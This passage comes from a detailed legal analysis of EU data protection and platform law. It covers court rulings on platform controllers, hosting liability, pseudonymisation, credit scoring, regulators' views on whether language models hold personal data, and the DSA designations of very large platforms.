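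A company can therefore be exempt from one claim over an upload but not from another. If a user posts a photograph without permission, the photographer's copyright claim falls under the hosting rules, and the site is exempt from liability until it receives a notice. The exemption is no defence if the person in the photograph brings a data protection claim. Keller gives the example of a politician who could ask for a false post to be removed either as defamation under the DSA's procedure or as unlawful processing under the GDPR. The GDPR route may leave out rights that the DSA gives the person who posted, such as being told of the removal and being able to appeal. Data protection authorities and courts have generally prohibited such notifications when search engines remove links.

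The DSA uses the phrase "without prejudice" where the directive uses "shall not apply", so some lawyers have asked whether the new law puts the two regimes on an equal footing, which would require a court to reconcile them. The law firm Linklaters expects the same result under the DSA as under the directive, and Keller reports similar scepticism from several European specialists.

### An extension of earlier cases, or a break with them

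Some lawyers see little new in *Russmedia*. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* concludes that the Court combined two established elements, a broad and functional idea of control and a strict separation between data protection and intermediary liability. Earlier law gives this view good support. *Lindqvist* settled in 2003 that putting someone's details on a web page is processing, and *Google Spain* made a search engine responsible for presenting other people's pages. Publi24 was closer to the data than Fashion ID or IAB Europe, since the unlawful publication happened on its own site. The clause excluding data protection from the directive dates from 2000.

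Critics mainly object to the checks before publication, because an operator has to examine every advertisement to find the few that contain sensitive data. In *L'Oréal v eBay*, the Court had said that judges may not make a marketplace monitor all the data of all its customers. In *Russmedia*, it said that the operator's duties "cannot, in any event, be classified as" a general monitoring obligation, but hardly explained why. Its best argument may be that the duty covers one category of data and depends on risk, since the Court has accepted some specific monitoring before. However, when it upheld the filtering rules in the 2019 copyright directive, it relied on that law's safeguards, including protection for parody and a fast complaints procedure, and it mentioned no such safeguards in *Russmedia*.

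*SABAM v Netlog* is even harder to reconcile with *Russmedia*. The Court refused the general filter there partly because of the directive, which did not apply to Russmedia's duties. But it also relied on users' fundamental rights, which apply whatever the directive covers. In *Russmedia* the judges weighed privacy and data protection but left out freedom of expression, although Szpunar had drawn attention to it. The finding that Russmedia was a controller extends the case law fairly predictably, but the duty to screen advertisements in advance is new, and the Court did not fully justify it.

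Commentators also disagree about which services the judgment covers. A note on LexBlog emphasises the specific facts, a severe breach of privacy through sensitive data on a marketplace. FitzGerald describes a middle position that would limit the judgment to online marketplaces, a term the Court used throughout but did not define. The Court's reasoning is a difficulty for both readings, because it depends on Russmedia being a controller, not on selling or advertising. Linklaters thinks the judgment could also cover ordinary posts. Even on a narrow reading, a platform would have to examine harmless posts to find deeply harmful ones.

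Keller expects the largest platforms to cope because they already screen uploads, while smaller rivals may not be able to afford screening. Both she and FitzGerald expect companies to remove lawful posts to be safe. In *EuGH stärkt Betroffene digitaler Gewalt auf Online-Plattformen* (2025), the German women lawyers' association, Deutscher Juristinnenbund, welcomed the judgment because victims of digital violence can bring claims directly against platforms. This mattered a great deal to the woman in Cluj, since nobody knew who had placed the advertisement.

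### How authorities and national courts responded

On the day of the judgment, the data protection authorities of Berlin and Hamburg attributed the result partly to the terms of use and stated that a hosting service in that position must look for sensitive data before publication (BlnBDI and HmbBfDI, 2025).

In May 2026 Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) published a much more detailed position. Within Germany it is responsible for Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google's reviews, although Ireland's authority leads on Meta and Google for the EU. HmbBfDI's *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026) concludes that social networks can also be controllers of what users post about others, in particular if they rank posts in their own economic interest or claim extensive rights over them. It then sets out duties that vary with the type of account.

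| Situation | What Hamburg expects of a social network that is a controller |
|---|---|
| Purely commercial accounts | checks for sensitive data before publication, which may include identifying the account holder |
| Accounts of organisations | identification and advance checks may be necessary, depending on the circumstances |
| Private accounts | as a rule, no advance checks and no general duty to identify users |
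| Any account, after a report | removal, and measures against posts that recognisably repeat the same unlawful content |

Hamburg justifies the exemption for private accounts with freedom of expression. Checking every private post would delay or block lawful ones, especially in political debates, and might discourage people from posting. Hamburg also cites *L'Oréal v eBay*, where the Court discussed identifying only sellers who acted in the course of trade. The exemption is a sensible compromise and deals with much of the criticism, but the Court did not strike this balance itself, and Hamburg's position does not bind judges or other authorities.

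A German case that started before *Russmedia* concerns the last row of the table. Renate Künast, a Green politician, wants Facebook to find and remove posts that repeat an invented quotation, without her having to report each one. The Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt ruled in January 2024 that Facebook had to do this. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had previously held that a platform's duties begin when specific content is reported. The Federal Court suspended the Künast case to wait for *Russmedia*, and according to Loschelder (2026) the case was still pending in June 2026.

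Judges can also still use the older route. In January 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Munich granted an urgent application against a social network over a fake profile. The court relied on German rules about names, images and personality rights, and the network's duty depended on the victim having complained first (OLG München, *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils*, 2026).

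The European Data Protection Board's *Interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) announced guidelines on the two laws in September, less than three months before the judgment, so the guidelines could not take it into account. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the Court confirmed the approach in these guidelines, whereas FitzGerald finds that it departed from the Board's position. They may both be right, because FitzGerald refers to the Board's older guidelines on who is a controller. FitzGerald also called on the EU legislature to consider clarifying the law. It had not been amended by April 2026, when Keller placed her hopes in national courts.

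### The active role in 2026

The Court then narrowed the hosting exemption. Coyote System, a French company, offers a driving assistance service that passes on users' reports of roadside checks. It challenged a decree on France's power to forbid such services to pass on the location of certain checks. The Court joined the case with a challenge by two Czech companies to French age checks for pornographic sites. On 16 June 2026, it held that a provider that determines by algorithm "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" to pass on information controls that information and is not exempt (CJEU, *Information society services*, 2026).

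A month later, in a case about YouTube, the Court summarised the new rule (full text in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH*, 2026). Either knowledge or control is enough to lose the exemption, so an operator that controls uploads through its software loses it even if it never becomes aware of them. An operator that merely categorises and indexes information to make it more accessible still keeps the exemption, but not if its algorithm determines dissemination "in the interest of the operator or its service".

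This is formally compatible with *YouTube and Cyando*, where the Court held that recommendations do not prove specific knowledge, but in practice it removes much of the reassurance that platforms took from that judgment. A feed that keeps people on a site longer serves the operator's interest, and large social networks generally have one. Conventus Law writes that the Court has "largely swept away" the hosting defence. According to Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026), a provider with this kind of control also loses the benefit of the ban on general monitoring. A ranking system that only matches results to a user's search may still qualify for the exemption, but the Court has not explained how to separate the user's interest from the operator's when one system serves both.

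The YouTube case concerned Google's knowledge of the videos it hosted. Italian law forbids promoting gambling, and in July 2022 the country's communications regulator, AGCOM, fined Google €750,000 because a creator's videos on five YouTube channels did so. It also ordered Google to remove 630 videos. The creator belonged to YouTube's partner programme and shared the advertising revenue with Google. Before accepting a partner, Google examines the channel's main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and their titles and descriptions. An administrative court in Lazio held that Google was an exempt host, and AGCOM appealed to Italy's Council of State.

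On 16 July 2026, the CJEU ruled in *Multimedia platforms* that Google may be liable. An operator does not lose the hosting exemption merely because it comes across an illegal video by chance, receives a notice or uses detection software. But it can lose the exemption without knowing everything on its site. If its examination of a user's channel, by people or software, gives it knowledge of the channel's essential content, it is no longer neutral towards that channel. The Court thought that Google could not reasonably have been unaware that the channels in this case were about gambling, but left the Council of State to verify this.

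Sharing revenue was not enough by itself to take Google outside the hosting exemption, which fits the Court's view since *Google France* that a host may charge for its service. The deciding factor was the examination that came with the contract. This gives platforms an incentive to examine partners less carefully. Article 7 of the DSA may not remove that incentive, because it protects searches for illegal content and Google was also assessing originality and quality.

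The same judgment offers some indirect support for *Russmedia*. The Court held that the e-Commerce Directive's exclusion for gambling covers gambling advertisements but not neutral storage of them. Although the Court normally reads exceptions strictly, it stated that the exclusions in the article containing this one are worded broadly and need a broad reading. The data protection exclusion is in the same article.

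Together, these rulings bring the meanings of "control" in the early hosting and data protection cases closer together. An operator that designs its ranking in its own interest can now be a controller under the GDPR and lose the hosting exemption on much the same evidence. However, organising advertisements under headings counted against Russmedia in data protection law, while a host can categorise uploads to make them accessible without losing its exemption. A plain classifieds site can therefore still be a protected host for trade mark claims and a fully responsible controller for personal data.

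Applying the 2026 rulings to the DSA is harder, because that law's duties also depend on whether a service is a host. The Court withheld the exemption and also held that a service with such an algorithm is not one that "consists of the storage" of users' information. The DSA defines hosting in nearly the same words. Taken literally, this would mean that a social network with such a feed is not an online platform under the DSA, so the rules on recommendation systems that the legislature wrote for such services would not apply to it. The more plausible reading is that the network still has a host's duties and loses only its protection from liability. The Court did not have to choose between these readings, because it was interpreting the directive in both cases.

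## 2016 to 2026: whether personal data and automated decisions include scores and AI models

The rulings on controllers and hosts decided who is responsible for information about people. The GDPR applies only to personal data, and in most of those cases nobody doubted that the information qualified. It is less obvious that the definition covers a number that identifies someone only when combined with another company's records, or a language model trained on text about millions of people. The definition requires the person to be identifiable, but does not specify by whom.

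### Breyer: identifiable by whom

Patrick Breyer sued the German state to stop its websites from storing visitors' IP addresses. Most of the sites logged the address with the page, the search terms and the time, to fend off attacks and help prosecute attackers. The addresses were dynamic, meaning the visitor's internet access provider assigns a new one for each connection. The government could not tell from the address who had visited, but the access provider could.

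The CJEU's *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016) describes two views that divided German scholars. The "objective" view treats an IP address as personal data for everyone if anyone can identify the user, while the "relative" view treats it as personal data only for those who can identify the user without disproportionate effort. The Court had held in 2011 that IP addresses are personal data when access providers collect them, but that did not settle whether they are personal data when a website operator collects them.

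The judges relied on the word "indirectly" in the definition of personal data and on recital 26 of the Data Protection Directive, which refers to means "likely reasonably to be used" by the controller or by any other person. They inferred that data can be personal even if no one person holds all the identifying information. But a means does not count if the law prohibits the identification, or if identification would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of it is "insignificant".

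German law did not let internet access providers give a user's name directly to a website operator. After a cyberattack, though, the operator could apparently contact the authorities, who could obtain the name and prosecute. The Court left German judges to verify this, but held that dynamic IP addresses are personal data for a website operator with such legal means.

The Court applied the test generously, since the legal route to identifying visitors seems to open only after an attack, yet the ruling covers the addresses of visitors who never attack the sites. The test still limits what counts as personal data, much as the technical criterion kept Gmail out of telecoms law. Classifying the addresses as personal data also did not make the logs unlawful. In the same judgment, the Court held that German law had to weigh the interest in keeping the sites running against the visitors' rights before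 it could rule out storage for that purpose.

### The Single Resolution Board: one set of data, two answers

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, put Banco Popular Español into resolution. It later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which was valuing the resolution's effects on the shareholders and creditors. It first pseudonymised the comments by replacing the commenters' identities with codes, and it kept the table that matched codes to people.

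Several authors complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, agreed with them. The General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed. In its oral pleading, the EDPS (2025) argued that the comments remained personal data because the SRB could identify the authors, even if Deloitte could not obtain the table. This argument is close to the objective view in *Breyer*. The European Data Protection Board supported the EDPS, and the European Commission supported the SRB, according to the CJEU's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

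The press release CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises the ruling of 4 September 2025, which gave each side part of what it wanted:

- The comments related to their authors. An opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it, so the EDPS did not have to examine each comment's content, purpose or effects.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in all cases and for everyone. Depending on the circumstances, the codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone.
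- The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte. That duty belongs to the relationship between the SRB and the authors, so what matters is whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments.

On the second point, the Court reasoned that the recital about reasonably likely means would otherwise be "deprived of any practical effect", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025). The Court usually uses the principle of practical effectiveness to broaden terms that define a law's scope, but here it used the principle to limit one. The same commentary gives a practical reason for the limit, which is that a controller can't fulfil some duties, such as informing people, unless it can identify them. Advocate General Jääskinen had made a similar argument for search engines in *Google Spain*, but the Court did not accept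 it.

The same comment can therefore be personal data in the SRB's files but not in Deloitte's. Coding the data may free the recipient from data protection law, but the organisation that collected them keeps its duties, including disclosing the recipient. The case concerned the separate regulation for EU bodies, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the definitions in that regulation are identical to the GDPR's. The Court sent the rest of the case back to the General Court.

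### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

Two organisations can also divide a decision between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, groups people with others who have similar characteristics to predict whether they will repay a loan, and sends the resulting scores to its business customers. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

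The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The person can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. These rules would apply to SCHUFA only if calculating a score was itself a decision.

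In December 2023 the CJEU (2023) held that a credit score is an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under recital 71 it may include "a measure", and the Court found the concept broad enough to cover a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The effect on the woman was significant because, on the Wiesbaden court's findings, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

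The Court's main argument from purpose was that a narrower reading of Article 22 would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's calculation would be a preparatory act outside the article. The woman would be unable to demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because it would have made no decision. The bank would be unable to explain the score either, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates it. As in the *Skype* case, the Court did not let a division of work between companies take an activity outside the law.

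The ruling is weakest on the text, since it is odd to call a score a decision when another company still has to respond to it. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that on this point the Court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends on how its customers use the score, which may be a decision if a bank nearly always follows it but only information if the bank weighs it against other evidence. The Court did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score for it to count as a decision.

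The reasoning also applies outside credit. Recital 71 mentions recruitment without human intervention, so a company that sells automated rankings of job applicants could be in SCHUFA's position if employers routinely follow them. This would probably be true even if a manager signed every rejection. The Wiesbaden judges still had to decide whether German law authorised the scoring, which they doubted because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores and not their calculation.

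### Hamburg: a language model stores no personal data

Regulators were the first to apply these definitions to AI models. They broadly agree that training a model on personal data is processing, and that a chatbot's answers can contain personal data. They disagree about whether the finished model itself contains personal data. If it does, everyone who stores or runs it needs a lawful ground under the GDPR, and people might demand that the developer correct or erase the data about them in the model.

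In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority took the view, in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that a large language model stores no personal data. According to the paper, software splits the training text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and converts them into numbers. During training the model learns how likely tokens are to follow one another in different contexts. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model retains only that "ller" often follows "Mü". Unlike an encrypted file, the model also has no key that would restore the complete training text.

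Hamburg compares token relationships with what the Court has accepted as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and the consent codes in the IAB Europe case. It finds that each of these serves to point to a particular person or that person's property, while token relationships reflect patterns of language. On this view the information does not "relate" to anyone, so the *Breyer* question about means of identification does not arise.

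Hamburg adds a fallback argument. Researchers have made models reproduce training data, but the attacks need expertise, time and usually the original training data to confirm that the output is genuine, not coincidental. That may be the disproportionate effort that *Breyer* excludes, and bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be illegal. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

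### The Board: anonymity needs proof

The Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion in September 2024, because the national authorities had no common position. The Board concluded that December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must assess each one. A model built to provide personal data from its training, for example by imitating a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. In other models, information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, even though nobody intended it.

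A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the risk is insignificant that someone will extract personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. The word "insignificant" comes from *Breyer*, as does the instruction to consider all means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The assessment includes the cost and time required, the available technology and who has access. A model that only a company's employees can use may therefore need less testing than one that anyone can download.

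| | Hamburg, July 2024 | European Data Protection Board, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a finished language model contain personal data? | no | it depends on the model |
| What follows if someone extracts training data? | it is doubtful that the model stored personal data in the legal sense | the model is not anonymous if the means were reasonably likely to be used |
| What must the developer show? | nothing about the model itself | evidence that the risk is insignificant |
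| May a company use a model that another company trained unlawfully? | yes, the developer alone is responsible for the breach | if the model is not anonymous, the company should first check how the developer trained it |

The Board's opinion is guidance, but authorities should take "utmost account" of it. If one authority does not follow it, the others can start the procedure that led to the binding decision against WhatsApp.

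### Extraction and memorisation as evidence

A model memorises when it retains particular passages from its training data in addition to general patterns. Extraction recovers those passages. The Board treats successful extraction as evidence that a model is not anonymous. It also cites research on less direct attacks such as membership inference, in which an attacker estimates whether a particular record was in the training data. Hamburg sets such attacks aside because they do not recover the record or prove that the model stored it. The Board counts them because it asks what someone can learn about a person from the model, whatever form the information takes inside it.

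The Opinion lists the kinds of evidence that an authority may consider:

- how the developer selected sources and filtered out personal data before training
- whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single record has much influence
- measures that make personal data less likely to appear in answers
- internal or external audits of whether the developer built the model as planned
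- tests against known attacks, with their number, scope and results
- documents such as risk assessments and the ratio of training data to parameters

None of this evidence is conclusive. Measures applied to a model's answers may not help against someone who has the model itself, and passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covered. If the documents do not allow an authority to confirm that the measures were effective, it may find that the developer has breached the GDPR's accountability principle. In practice, the developer therefore bears the burden of proving that the model is anonymous. This burden is hard to meet for a large model trained on web pages, because the risk of personal data being extracted must be insignificant for every individual.

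The Board's view fits the case law better than Hamburg's main argument does. The definition refers to "any information", and in the SRB case the court treated opinions as relating to their authors without considering the opinions' function. Hamburg's argument about effort is stronger because it applies the *Breyer* test, but it can support a conclusion only about a particular model at a particular time. Attacks may later take less effort, and Hamburg's comparison with what an average user could do is too lenient because the test also covers what other people could do. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on the subject in July 2025 and stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

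The SRB ruling came nine months after the Opinion and may help companies that only use models. The Hamburg regulator observed that confirming an extraction usually requires the training data. The developer has that data but a small firm running the model does not, so the same model could be personal data for the developer and not for the firm. The Court has not applied its ruling in this way, and the firm would still have to address the possibility that ordinary queries reveal someone's details.

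### The fine against OpenAI and other cases

The best-known enforcement case ended without answering these questions. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data in March 2023, ten days after a fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It lifted the ban in April on conditions. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, had not reported the fault and did not check users' ages.

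The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The Irish authority had become the lead authority in February 2024, when it recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judges followed a 2019 opinion of the Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before the Irish authority took over. The court replied that it would then have to examine the merits before it could decide which authority was competent.

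The allegations remain unresolved, and the Irish authority would now have to pursue them. Even if the fine had been upheld, it would have shown little about whether a model is personal data, because the Garante objected to the training, which Hamburg also regards as processing.

Most other cases have also concerned how AI models are trained or the services that use them. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the American company behind the chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly for lacking a legal basis. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts, and accepted that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests.

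The closest judgment on whether AI models store their training data comes from copyright law. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI, holding that models able to reproduce song lyrics contained copies of them, even if only as probability values. A first-instance copyright ruling does not determine what counts as personal data, but its reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg data protection authority's view that a model keeps only abstract patterns.

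### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, two months after the SRB ruling, the Commission proposed to write the relative approach into the GDPR as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The Commission said it was taking account of the Court's case law, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

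The proposed wording on later recipients went further than the case law. In a 2023 judgment on vehicle identification numbers, the Court had held that the numbers can indirectly be personal data for a manufacturer that makes them available to businesses that can link them to owners. A developer that released a model but could not identify anyone from it could have used the wording to argue that what others might extract was irrelevant.

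Member states removed the proposed new definition of personal data in their first compromise text, dated 20 February 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reported that they also deleted a proposed Article 41a on the use of pseudonymisation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The Council takes this position into negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission.

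Until the legislature adopts an amendment, the current wording applies as the Court interpreted it in the SRB case. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) cites its authors' earlier argument that new exemptions would achieve little without institutional reform, because the authorities that had read the GDPR broadly would read the exemptions narrowly. That may be true of the authorities, but in the SRB case the Court limited the definition of personal data against the EDPS's arguments, without any change to the text.

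## 2023 to 2026: the first court rulings on "very large" platforms

The DSA's strictest category depends mainly on a number, whereas most of the scope terms so far depend on words that judges can read broadly or narrowly, such as "determines" or "likely reasonably to be used". The Commission must designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" once it has an average of 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU. Companies have still disputed several points, including who counts as a recipient. In five judgments between September 2025 and October 2026, the General Court dismissed challenges by Zalando, Amazon and the operator of the adult site Stripchat to their designations, and annulled the decisions that set Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees.

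### From a published number to a designation

Online platforms have to publish their average number of monthly active recipients in the EU, calculated over six months. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), Amazon published a statement on 17 February 2023 that its online shop had more than 45 million active recipients. Five days later the Commission sent Amazon preliminary findings and informed Luxembourg, where the company is established. Luxembourg had no objections, and Amazon did not dispute that the shop met the criteria. The Commission designated the shop a very large online platform on 25 April.

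The threshold equals 10% of the EU's population. The legislature reasoned in recital 76 that platforms with this reach can cause risks to society that differ in scope and impact from those of smaller platforms. A platform above the threshold cannot avoid designation by proving that it is harmless. The DMA, by contrast, lets a company that meets its thresholds try to rebut the presumption that it is a gatekeeper, as TikTok's owner, Bytedance, tried to do.

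Designation brings a long list of duties. The provider has to:

- assess the systemic risks of its service, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security and health, and reduce them, if necessary by changing the service's design
- pay for independent audits
- offer a version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling
- publish a searchable repository of the advertisements it displays
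- give researchers access to data
- set up an internal compliance department, publish transparency reports and pay the Commission an annual fee

An active recipient is anyone who has engaged with the platform during the month. Seeing information that the platform hosts and displays is enough, so a visitor who reads a listing without buying anything counts.

### Zalando: a shop and a platform on the same pages

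Zalando sells fashion and beauty products itself, under the name Zalando Retail, and lets other sellers offer theirs on its site through a Partner Programme. It argued that being a hybrid service makes it different from other online giants, according to the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ. In February 2023 Zalando published a figure of 83.341 million active recipients for the whole site, but argued that only the Partner Programme counted. Partners' products made up 37% of the value of everything sold, so Zalando attributed 37% of its recipients to them, or 30.836 million. The Commission used the full figure.

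The General Court agreed with Zalando that its retail business is not a hosting service. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that Zalando Retail stores only Zalando's own information. The Partner Programme, however, stores and publishes images and descriptions from other sellers. Zalando edits and supplements them to suit its shop, but they still come at least partly from the sellers, and that was enough to make the site an online platform.

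Zalando's best argument against this came from the case law on hosts. In *L'Oréal v eBay*, the Court of Justice had held that a company with an active role is not an intermediary, and a shop that rewrites its sellers' product descriptions seems to have such a role. If Zalando was not an intermediary, it could not be a host or an online platform either. According to the monthly case-law digest of the Court of Justice of the European Union for August and September 2025, the active-role test served to limit the exemption from liability, and it interpreted a part of the e-Commerce Directive that the DSA has since deleted. The General Court therefore did not use it to decide who has duties under the DSA.

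The argument from deletion is fairly weak, since the DSA kept both the exemption and the active-role test. The argument from purpose is stronger, because on Zalando's reading a platform could reduce its duties by interfering more with what its sellers publish. But the ruling means that a company can have all the duties of a platform without a host's protection from liability.

The General Court then had to decide how many people had seen the partners' listings. Zalando's calculation was unsuitable because it used the value of sales, and a person can be an active recipient without buying anything. For example, someone might look at a partner's coat and then buy one from Zalando. It was also difficult to separate the two audiences because Zalando and a partner selling the same product shared one product page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing details such as the size.

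Zalando could not say which of the 83 million people had seen partners' information, so the General Court allowed the Commission to presume that all of them had. The law firm A&L Goodbody notes that Zalando remained free to count only those who had, if it had a reliable way to do so. The missing data therefore worked against Zalando, which had designed the pages and was best placed to collect it.

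The presumption probably did not change the outcome. Zalando would have fallen below the threshold only if more than 38 million visitors, or 46% of its audience, had seen no partner's product. That is unlikely in a shop where partners account for more than a third of sales and their products appear beside Zalando's own. The presumption could decide a closer case. A hybrid company that wants a lower count has a reason to keep its own products and its partners' products on separate pages, much as SkypeOut was separate from the rest of Skype.

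### Who counts, and who chooses the method

The DSA allows the Commission to set a counting method in a delegated act, a general rule that supplements a law. The Commission had not adopted one when the General Court ruled. Zalando argued that the rules were therefore too vague to provide legal certainty. The General Court replied that the definition has to suit very different kinds of platform, and that until a delegated act exists, each provider must choose a reliable method itself.

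The method may overcount recipients but not undercount them. Under recital 77, providers should count each person only once where possible and may leave out automated visits, but they do not have to track people or process more personal data to do this. A provider that cannot recognise the same person on a phone and a laptop therefore counts two recipients, and one that cannot identify bots counts them as people.

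Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act* lists people whom a provider may not leave out if it knows that they saw content on the platform. It may not exclude them merely because they

- were in a member state where the provider does not operate or deliver,
- had not registered or had not bought anything,
- had been inactive for a while, such as 30 minutes,
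- had refused cookies, or
- had used the app instead of the website.

Zalando also relied on the German text of the DSA, which refers to recipients who have their "Sitz", or domicile, in the Union. The other language versions show that the relevant place is where people are when they see the information. The General Court added that Zalando had itself counted its visitors this way, which made it hard to argue that the rule was unclear.

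Providers can still leave out uses that they regard as unintended, such as very short visits. Mason Hayes & Curran report that providers' minimum visit length ranges from 3 to 45 seconds, and that Zalando had chosen 10. A longer minimum lowers the published count, even for otherwise identical platforms. According to A&L Goodbody, the General Court suggested that any poor counting by other providers was their own failure to comply, not a defect in the law.

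That answer is reasonable for Zalando, which was far above the threshold by its own count. It is less satisfactory for platforms near 45 million, because a choice about seconds could determine whether they have to pay for audits. Outsiders may also find the choice hard to check, since many providers publish only that they are below 45 million. The General Court noted this practice without criticising it. After the judgment, Zalando said it would keep advocating "clearer, less ambiguous definitions", according to Eunseo Hong's report for Courthouse News.

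### Meta and TikTok: the right method in the wrong act

A week after Zalando lost, Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, and TikTok won a case that also concerned the number of active recipients. The Commission funds its supervision by dividing the cost among the very large services in proportion to their active recipients, so each provider's share depends on how all the others count. The Commission doubted that the providers' methods were consistent and lacked data from some of them, so it devised a common method. It attached this method to each of the decisions of 27 November 2023 that set that year's fees, and Meta and TikTok challenged theirs.

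On 10 September 2025 the General Court accepted that the Commission could use a common method, which it considered sensible because it served transparency and equal treatment. It also held that the Commission did not have to prefer the providers' published numbers to other information. But it found that the Commission had put the method in the wrong kind of legal act.

The DSA requires the Commission to set out the detailed method for calculating fees in a delegated act. The Commission had adopted one, but on the number of recipients it only named three possible sources of information:

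1. the number that the provider publishes,
2. information that the Commission requests from the provider, and
3. any other information available to the Commission.

The method for counting recipients appeared only in annexes to implementing acts, in this case decisions addressed to individual companies. The General Court held that the number of recipients is an "essential and indispensable" element of the fee, so at least the main elements of the method belonged in the delegated act. Otherwise the Commission could avoid the scrutiny that delegated acts go through. A general act also lets every provider see the method before being charged.

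The judgments annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok but did not affect the platforms' designations or the duty to pay a fee. Because the Commission had to adopt rules on counting users before it could issue new decisions, the General Court kept the annulled ones in effect until the Commission replaced them, for up to 12 months after the judgments became final. Meta and TikTok therefore received no immediate refund. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the General Court left open whether the Commission may base a fee on a provider's whole corporate group.

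The lack of a delegated act on counting was fatal in these cases but not in Zalando's, mainly because the DSA permits a delegated act on counting for designations but requires one on fees. The cases also differed in who chose the counting method. Zalando had used its own and complained that nobody had prescribed one, whereas Meta and TikTok objected to the one the Commission had imposed on them.

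The two results are still in some tension. The General Court held in the fee cases that the number of active recipients must have the same meaning throughout the DSA, yet a provider can use its own counting method for designation and then pay a fee based on the Commission's. A&L Goodbody wrote on 9 September that the Zalando judgment had arguably reduced the pressure on the Commission to adopt a delegated act, but the fee rulings restored much of that pressure the next day.

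### Amazon: is the size of an audience a measure of risk?

Amazon argued that the user threshold was unlawful because it covered marketplaces that do not cause the risks the DSA is meant to prevent. It did not dispute its user numbers. Companies can rarely challenge a law that applies to everyone directly in court, but Article 277 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company challenging a decision argue that the law behind it is invalid.

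The Commission objected that Amazon was really attacking the duties of very large platforms, and that these were not the legal basis of the designation. The General Court disagreed, because the designation applied the 45 million-user threshold and would be unlawful if the threshold was. A company can therefore contest the threshold, together with the duties that follow from it, as soon as it is designated, without first breaking a rule and waiting for a fine.

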